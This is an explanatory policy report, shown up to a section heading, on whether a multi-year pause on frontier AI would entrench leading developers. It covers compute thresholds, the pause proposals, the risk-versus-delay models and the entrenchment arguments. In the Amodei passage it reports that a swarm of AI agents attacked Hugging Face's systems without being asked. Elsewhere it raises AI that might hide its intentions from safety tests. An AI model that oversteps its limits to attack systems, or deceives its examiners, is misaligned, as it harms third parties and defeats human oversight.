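# Would a multi-year moratorium on frontier AI entrench the leading developers, and could its design prevent that?

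## What is a multi-year moratorium on frontier AI, and who has asked for one?

A moratorium on frontier AI, more commonly called a "pause", is a rule or agreement that stops developers from training the most capable AI models, either for a stated time or until they meet a stated condition. Supporters want time for safety research and for regulators to catch up with a fast-moving technology. Critics worry about entrenchment, which is a lasting advantage that the leaders (the developers at the frontier when the pause starts) keep because the rules hold followers back, not because their products are better. They argue that if nobody may train a better model, followers cannot overtake the leaders.

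The risk of entrenching the leading developers depends a good deal on the kind of pause. Proposed pauses range from six months to permanent, and some of the best-known calls to slow down in 2026 are not calls for a moratorium.

### Training, compute and thresholds

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build a frontier model from a neural network, which is in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network predicts each next short piece of text (a token), and the developer slightly adjusts the parameters to bring its predictions closer to the real text. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on human ratings and on tasks with answers that software can check, such as programming problems, so that it can follow instructions and carry out work.

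All of this is arithmetic, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For pretraining there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter for the prediction and about four more for the correction. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 10²⁶. An AI chip from around 2023 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, training would take close to 8,000 years on one chip, but a developer with 30,000 chips could finish in a little over three months.

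Rules measure training runs in operations because a developer can work out the compute in advance, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. Runs this large are also hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which keeps large projects visible to outsiders, though they say this could change. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) lists chip tracking, energy monitoring and inspections of data centres and chip factories among the ways to check that no forbidden run is under way.

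A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule covers a model. According to the unofficial bill tracker CongressDocket, the US Senate bill S. 2938 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but allows another definition if the Secretary of Energy proposes one and Congress approves it. PauseAI sets its threshold at 10²⁵. By the arithmetic above, reaching that takes 3,000 chips running for three months instead of 30,000, so the lower threshold would cover many more of the developers behind the leaders, as well as the leaders themselves.

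Compute thresholds also become outdated because algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in training methods, lets developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. PauseAI expects better hardware and algorithms to cut costs so far that someone could eventually train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. It says governments should therefore consider limiting the publication of training methods and even the improvement of chips. In addition to using a compute threshold, its proposed pause would cover any model with more than 10¹² parameters and any model likely to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

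Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. A ban on new training does not recall the copies already in circulation, and people can keep adapting them with a small fraction of the original training compute, probably well below any threshold now under discussion.

### From six months to forever

The first widely known proposal, which was also for the shortest pause, came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

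A later plan covered a much longer period. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by ControlAI, a campaign organisation in London, proposed measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability in nearly every field) for 20 years. The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal did not specify a length. It called for a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs. It also urged individual countries, especially the United States, to pause immediately, but acknowledged that a treaty was needed because no country or company would give up its competitive position for long while others carried on.

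Barnett and Scher belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks the current course of AI development is likely to cause human extinction. They want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier AI on demand, and later use it for a worldwide Halt that might last decades. In their comparison of four possible futures, they rate the Halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for "bad lock-in", meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. This is a bigger and more political fear than leading developers keeping their market position, but it shows that the strongest advocates of a halt see concentrated control as its weakest point.

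The newest proposal is a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People often conflate these two measures in public debate. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

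He had proposed a different kind of pause in the spring. His bill of 25 March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Such a freeze would limit future compute but leave existing data centres with their current owners.

| Proposal | Length | Scope | Trigger | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate; government action if laboratories refuse | The period runs out |
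| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 20 years | Superintelligence, and capabilities that lead towards it | Immediate national laws, then international institutions | The period runs out, ideally with a science of safe AI in hand |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Open | Models above 10²⁵ operations, above 10¹² parameters, or likely to exceed GPT-4 | A UN-wide treaty, with national pauses at once | Proof of safety and democratic control; possibly never |
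| Barnett and Scher (MIRI), May 2025 | Open, possibly decades | Development and deployment of frontier AI worldwide | Political will, once an Off Switch exists | Justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026: pause | Open | Advanced AI development in the United States | Enactment | A new federal agency has rules and model review in place |
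| Sanders and Casar, September 2026: ban | Permanent | Superintelligence | Enactment | Nothing |

Only ControlAI's plan names a number of years, though the Future of Life Institute's letter also proposes a pause of fixed length. Under either proposal, a developer behind the leaders would know roughly when it could compete again, and investors could decide whether to keep funding it until then.

PauseAI, MIRI's team and the temporary half of the Sanders-Casar bill would end a pause only when a condition is met. Such a pause may be short or very long, and whoever judges whether developers or the government have met the condition has a great deal of power over the market. The Sanders-Casar pause could last months or years, since a legislature can see whether an agency has staff and rules. MIRI's depends on a scientific judgement about whether a field has reached "justified confidence". Experts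 may never agree on that, so the pause could outlast the careers of the people who start it.

A permanent ban instead caps capability and leaves work below the cap alone, so followers could in principle catch up with the leaders. Sanders and Casar's bill would add a pause to the ban, so followers could start catching up in earnest only after the new agency opens. Casar has stressed that the pause would not cover all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

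### What the companies have asked for

No leading American developer has publicly asked for a multi-year moratorium. Their staff and executives have asked for the ability to slow down together and, more recently, for short compulsory waits.

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the option of a verifiable pause, in which each participant can check that the others have stopped. A month later, employees across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They worry that AI systems may soon do most AI research, making capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They observe that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, and do not specify when the tools should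 be used or for how long.

The signatories include chief scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which fits the charge that such calls serve the leading developers. But they also include John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, both at younger companies with less to gain from preserving the current ranking. Sutskever warned in a personal comment that the effort works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make matters worse. Schulman wanted laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in.

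Anthropic's chief executive took up the employees' phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

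Amodei also explained why he had thought little of the 2023 letter. Models were then too weak to show the failures that safety researchers needed to study, so he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks today's models provide plenty of such failures to study. This is a fair point about research, but it also suits his company, which became a leading developer in the intervening years.

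His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access to each developer; common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He said expressly that pacing does not mean halting training. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, a figure that newspapers could mistake for the length of a pause. He promised that coordinated pacing would give developers this time without losing them commercial advantage or losing the United States its lead. That reassures policymakers in Washington, but those trailing the leaders may see it as entrenching the leaders' position.

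In a second essay, on 30 November, he rejected a moratorium, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that the benefits are great. He also said he believes safe development is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does support short waits. One of his legislative proposals would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.

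Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security and safety work by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gaps, a three-year moratorium would last many times longer than the lead that critics say it would protect, and what happened during those years would matter more than who was ahead at the start.

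Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published one arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which is closer to a cap on capability than a pause in development. Casar replied to Amodei the same evening that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it. Amodei also found little support on the right. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

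### Washington and Beijing up to December 2026

The White House opposes even a slowdown. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI called for a slower pace in September, President Donald Trump told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported him saying that a smart president was all the protection the country needed. At the United Nations on 22 September, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and promised to encourage superintelligence. He may not have meant superintelligence in the technical sense. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that he had just ordered his administration to use "super intelligence" as the new name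 for AI in general, and seemed unaware of the technical meaning.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to two motives. One is rivalry with China, which any American pause would seem to help. The other is suspicion of the executives asking for a slowdown, whose warnings Trump and his allies dismiss as overblown or self-serving. So those who want no rule at all already use the entrenchment argument.

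China's position on a pause is less clear. Garekar writes that China pursues its own governance of AI and that global cooperation looks unlikely before a major incident. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit the week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The chief executives of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council on the same day that they were willing to slow down and wanted global safety rules, according to Scripps News'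 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

Congress did little before the elections. The Republican majority had struggled to agree on much narrower rules, and the Sanders-Casar bill faced long odds, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Sanders and Casar had said in September that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress.

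The preparations since then point towards audits and disclosure. The FRONTIER Act is a bill for independent audits of AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising it to add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Its stated aim is to curb dangers without giving up American leadership, which is hard to reconcile with a long domestic pause.

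The administration is working through an accord with the industry. On 3 December its AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for milestones, none of which limits training. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the end of December as the deadline for each company to have an external auditor, and the end of January 2027 as the deadline for minimum internal controls and a first meeting of a board committee on compliance.

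The new Congress sits from January. Trump vowed on election night to veto Democratic legislation, according to WSVN's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, and repeated the next morning that he has "the power of the veto", according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a moratorium, which is doubtful because the bill comes from the party's progressive wing, its sponsors would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

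## What safety benefit could a pause of several years bring?

A pause makes the world safer if the reduction in risk from AI outweighs the harm done by waiting. Its main purpose is to give researchers time to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on better ways of testing whether a system is safe. Supporters of a pause think AI capabilities are growing faster than this research is progressing. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, could widen the gap.

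Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at every stage to make sure the next systems they build won't destroy humanity. Without that time, he argues, they fail and humanity is destroyed. He says that people who accept that this could happen, but still oppose any serious slowdown, are in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die".

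How long alignment research takes depends on who does it. Human researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do much of the work. A few years might then be enough for substantial progress, but the pause would have to leave researchers enough chips and access to capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would rather use a halt to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any biological version of that plan to take more than a decade, which is too long for a pause of several years.

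### How much delay is worth its cost?

The drawback of waiting is that people keep dying of other causes and civilisation stays exposed to other dangers, some of which a safe superintelligence might remove. Carlsmith roughly estimates both risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, an average risk of 0.75%. For existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that ends civilisation for good, he uses 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. He concludes that even if superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

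The reasoning fits in one line. Let P be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe if developers build it now, h the background risk during a year of waiting, and d the amount by which a year of safety work lowers P. Waiting improves the chance of reaching a good outcome when

(1 − h) × (1 − P + d) > 1 − P

which means, to a close approximation, when d is greater than h × (1 − P). If P is 20%, a year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points to benefit the average living person, and by only 0.08 points to benefit civilisation as a whole.

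Suppose a three-year pause lowers the risk that superintelligence kills everyone from 20% to 14%. An average person's chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence rises from 80% to 84%, and civilisation's chance of surviving rises from 80% to nearly 86%. If the pause lowers the risk only to 19%, civilisation's chance still rises slightly, but the average person's falls to 79%. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about the pause, because only some of them count future generations.

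Carlsmith thinks research could easily sustain the required rate of progress for years, though perhaps not for decades. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the risk or how quickly research reduces it. It also depends on the risk being fairly high at the start. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could justify a delay of at most about 16 months for the sake of people now alive, or about ten years for the sake of civilisation, even if research removed the risk entirely. Carlsmith criticises advocates who want a pause at such low levels of risk, or who would lift it only after a formal proof of safety.

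An earlier calculation supports his warning against demanding certainty. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs a one-off risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human mental work) against the dangers that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk.

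### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through that selfish version in detail, considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation. A safer method may be developed, but the patient could die waiting for it.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by holding death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old. Compared with never building it, launching at once then lengthens the average life unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97%. This striking figure has little to do with a temporary pause, because it leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. For that, Bostrom derives the delay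 t that maximises expected years of life:

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The best delay grows with the initial risk, but is shorter when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

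The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom assumes 40 years of remaining life, which gives a rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks that is considerably too high, though he says he hasn't fully traced the difference. The table compares the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at Carlsmith's rate of 0.75%. "Yearly fall" means the share of the remaining risk removed each year, not percentage points.

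| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year (Bostrom) | Best delay at 0.75% deaths a year (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

For a pause of a few years, the lower rate is more accurate. At Bostrom's rate of 2.5%, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. His rate spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people die late in life. Over a delay of decades, the people now alive would age and their death rate would rise, so the 20 years in the table is too long. Still, a pause of three to five years looks reasonable on Bostrom's method if the risk is 20% or more and research makes decent progress.

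Bostrom's more elaborate model supports a shorter, later pause. He argues that researchers can learn most once they have the dangerous system itself to study and can use it to help with the work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. With an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause in that scenario lasts about 16 months. In several other scenarios, reaching AGI sooner is better because the period of rapid safety progress starts earlier. This approach, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is nearly the opposite of a moratorium on training frontier models today.

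That advice assumes that someone will still be able to pause AI at a late stage of development. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI's technical governance team, examines the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. Carlsmith adds that dangers from less advanced AI, especially biological ones, may increase as development continues, making a late pause riskier than an early one. Bostrom notes, however, that pausing too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

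The sharpest criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* concerns its focus on the interests of existing people. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of those existing people, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In what appears to be his own reply to a critic on LessWrong, Bostrom writes that he would not defend this moral standpoint as the correct one, and sees it as one component of a more plausible view. In earlier work, from 2003, he showed that very long delays can in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. The 2026 paper is therefore better evidence against a pause of several decades than against one of several years.

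### Why rivals have to stop together

All these calculations assume that development really stops. A developer that is ahead can stop alone and use its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. Bostrom, like Amodei, thinks the lead is only a few months, and he adds that it isn't clear who has it. A developer that stops for longer than its lead falls behind, and the others go on creating the danger it hoped to prevent.

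People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by betraying it, although both would be better off if neither did. If AI development were like that, each country would race even if it knew the other had stopped. Only an outside mechanism, such as an enforceable agreement with penalties, could change the outcome.

Carlsmith shows that a country may have less incentive to race if its rival holds back. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival gets there first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the future is a compromise between what the two countries would have chosen. A country whose rival is racing has good reason to race too, because getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leads to a future it prefers if humanity survives.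 But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and control of the future may not be worth that.

For illustration, a country might value extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and a shared world at 0.75. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If the rival races, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a shared world is always valued halfway between a world the country leads and one its rival leads, the country would race against a rival that had stopped only if it valued a rival-led world less than about a ninth as much as one it led.

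Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will wait for it only if he trusts the other to stay. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If a government announces that its rival will surely cheat, it gives the rival a reason to cheat.

The comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A leader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% either way has little reason to hold back, and may not even want an agreement that stops everyone. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests that this is a real concern. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore have to start with some shared view of the risk and a way to check compliance.

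### Objections and replies

During a moratorium on training, safety researchers could still study existing models. Critics of the 2023 letter argued that a pause would leave them nothing new to study, because it would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. These critics pointed out that alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to work on before 2020, and that much of their theory turned out to have little bearing on later systems. Bostrom's model gives the objection some support, since he expects research to go fastest when researchers have the real system to work on. But the objection has weakened as models have improved, and Amodei, who once shared it, now thinks there are plenty of failures to study. Researchers will learn less from existing models as time passes, which is a good reason to let development resume in small, separately approved steps.

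The same critics feared a sudden jump when the pause ends, because developers could use all the chips, data and better methods that had accumulated during it (an overhang) at once. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, the same money would buy about 2.3 times as much after three years. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of about 23 over the same period. Together, these gains would give developers roughly 50 times as much effective compute for the same money, before counting any new data centres. That would compress several years of ordinary progress into the first training runs after the pause, leaving little time to notice and correct failures.

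The real figure would probably be lower. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, especially if researchers have fewer chips for experiments, and chip makers may invest less if nobody can train larger models. More importantly, the jump depends on how the pause ends. A regulator could raise the compute threshold in stages and require a new safety review at each one. It would need to keep doing this after the public thinks the pause is over, under heavy pressure to go faster.

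A third objection is that work would move elsewhere. Bostrom says it could go underground, to less scrupulous developers, to countries that refuse to take part, or into military programmes if the rule exempts national security. In the last case, the public would no longer be able to see the most dangerous work. Carlsmith replies that a government that seriously enforces a ban usually deters most people at home, as with research on chemical and biological weapons. The best way to limit work abroad is to control the supply chain. A handful of companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, make the machines and chips that frontier training needs, so a large coalition could keep them from countries that stay out. A pause by the United States alone would offer much less protection against work moving abroad.

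Carlsmith has no full answer to the fear that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. An agreement could in principle freeze everyone where they are, but he says democracies might regulate while authoritarian governments do not, or rivals might use the time and any shared information to catch up. He thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that this could matter, since a state with a decisive lead in AI might make its rule permanent. How much ground a leader would lose depends largely on whether methods can improve without large amounts of compute. Binding rivals to the pause as well removes part of the problem, but the whole safety benefit then depends on enforcement.

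Enforcement is easiest for compute, since inspectors can check chips and data centres. Carlsmith suggests that participants could build their approved data centres where others could attack them if the agreement broke down. Research on better methods is much harder to detect. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years after joining it. A surveillance system strong enough to find every small research project would itself be frightening and would risk concentrating power.

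In arms control, countries have sometimes found inventive ways around this kind of mistrust. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord described how one side could saw its weapons in half in the open, where the other side's spy planes could watch. He said people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. There is no equally simple way to show that nobody is working on a better training method.

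Rival powers may also struggle to agree on how to let development resume. A regulator within one country can read a company's safety case (its documented argument that the next step is acceptably safe) and keep the secrets in it from competitors, but rival powers may have no staff whom both sides trust to do that. The United States would assume that anything it showed to an international agency with Chinese inspectors would reach Chinese developers, and China would presumably assume the same about American inspectors. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on a complete stop than on a pause with an approval process, even though a complete stop makes less use of the time.

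Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, if it tightened the limits as methods improved. He doubts that this could work for decades. He also expects safety research to achieve the most in the first years of a pause, so the years when a pause is most justified overlap with those when governments could plausibly enforce it.

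### A date or a condition?

A fixed end date lets developers and investors plan ahead. It also limits abuse, because an official who wants to favour some companies or keep emergency powers has to stop when the law expires. But lawmakers have to choose the date before anyone knows how the safety research will go. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the risk after a three-year pause is still 36%, and ending the pause then would be recklessly early. If the work removes half of what remains each year, the risk falls to 6%, and ending the pause after three years would be fairly sensible.

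A conditional pause avoids this by tying its end to evidence. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* defines slowing down to include halting certain kinds of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible. Bostrom explored a related idea by adding safety tests to his model. Each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by another fifth, the system is tested again, and it fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe usually fails, and one with a 10% chance usually passes. The test can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but even this crude information improves the outcome. The best policy is to launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed delay doesn't allow.

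As with MIRI's Halt, the condition may never be met. If a system could hide its intentions from examiners, no test would prove it safe, and a strict standard could turn a pause into a ban. Bostrom describes how a pause could also become a ban if people decide on each planned launch date that it is too soon. Competition would normally end these delays, but a single international body with wide discretion might keep postponing the launch for a very long time.

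An end date gives less protection against a pause becoming permanent than it seems to. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the German government announced a three-month moratorium that shut down the country's oldest reactors for safety checks. Before the end of summer, parliament voted to close every nuclear plant by 2022, and the last three went offline in April 2023. The moratorium expired on time, but a permanent law had already replaced it. The example is imperfect because Germany had already decided on a nuclear exit around 2000 and had only recently extended the reactors' lives, so the moratorium revived an old policy with strong public support.

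Other moratoria have ended after the people involved used the time to write rules for resuming work. Biologists who stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 agreed on safety rules for resuming them the following year. The US government froze funding for some research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the freeze in 2017, after writing a new review process. An AI moratorium that started without any plan for such rules would be more likely to continue indefinitely, like the German one.

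A law could combine the two designs by ending the pause after, say, three years unless the legislature votes to extend it, and by allowing earlier approval for developers that pass agreed tests. Carlsmith argues against thinking in terms of a single pause. He would prefer standards that apply again at each new level of capability and can change with circumstances. For example, they could change if projects outside the agreement are catching up, because waiting for a very safe system might then only mean that someone else launches a less safe one first.

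A LessWrong post, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, proposes slowing development from now until superintelligence arrives, so that nobody has to guess the right moment to stop or restart. But regulators would have to control the speed of progress continuously, and the proposal relies partly on hardware that can detect whether a chip is training a model or running one.

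## How could a pause lock in the companies already ahead?

Companies behind the frontier have been the most outspoken about entrenchment. Several raised it with NPR in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace. WKAR's copy of the NPR report, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, quotes David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, as saying that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". The institute develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and Bellamy puts its model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

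Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto company Cohere, objects to a slowdown that companies arrange privately because he thinks it would favour the few laboratories that already have the most compute, money and ways of reaching customers. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, says people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Bellamy, Frosst and Perplexity have an obvious interest, because they or their employers compete with the leaders. Alvaro Bedoya, a Federal Trade Commissioner under President Biden, is the only one of the four critics whom NPR doesn't connect with an AI developer. He warns that once powerful incumbents control a market, smaller rivals must either sell themselves to an incumbent or close. NPR discloses that Anthropic helps to fund it, but that is unlikely to explain a report so unhelpful to Anthropic.

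These are predictions, and the critics offer no figures apart from Bellamy's six months. The most detailed figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic, one of the leaders, published in October before selling shares to the public. They make it possible to check parts of the argument for Anthropic, though the finances of OpenAI or Google may be quite different.

### Old models on sale, stronger ones in-house

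Suppose a law bans new training runs above a compute threshold but exempts existing models, which is known as grandfathering. One company finished training a model with 10²⁶ operations a month before the law took effect, and a follower had planned a run of the same size for six months later. The leader keeps selling its model, while the follower has to cancel its run. Customers who need that level of capability can buy only from companies that trained their models before the ban.

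Without a pause, the follower might always be six months behind. But within six months it would reach today's frontier capability, which is good enough for many customers, and each new generation of models would give it another chance to overtake. A three-year pause would extend that six-month wait to three and a half years. A training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, like PauseAI's, would limit the follower to a tenth of the compute that the leader had already used.

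How much market power a pause creates depends on how many companies are at the top. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three dominant builders of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. Three companies with similar models can still undercut one another on price during a pause. Start-ups that pay for access to those models would be more exposed. They often compete with their supplier's products, as Ramzanali and Wheeler point out, and a pause would remove the prospect of a new supplier at the frontier.

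The leading companies also have models that outsiders can't buy. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its safety standards, and has limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continues, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. A ban that covered only training would let the company keep these models. Its staff could use them to write code, plan experiments and improve products, while competitors rented weaker ones.

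Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours open-source models, described this advantage in his 2023 case against licensing AI development, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that people with the full model can build the next one faster than people who only have access to a restricted service, because they can retrain the model and study its inner workings. This was largely a forecast in 2023, but there is now some evidence for it. The research group METR, which Anthropic invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate doesn't separate unreleased models from those on sale, so it can't show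 how large the private advantage is.

A leader could also use its strongest model to write training examples for a smaller one below the threshold, then sell the smaller model. Howard noted that developers were already training on other models' outputs in 2023. Unless the law counted the compute behind the larger model, the leader could keep releasing better products during the pause. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor would slow this only briefly. Anthropic's own trial lasts just 14 days, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

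### Customers, data and distribution

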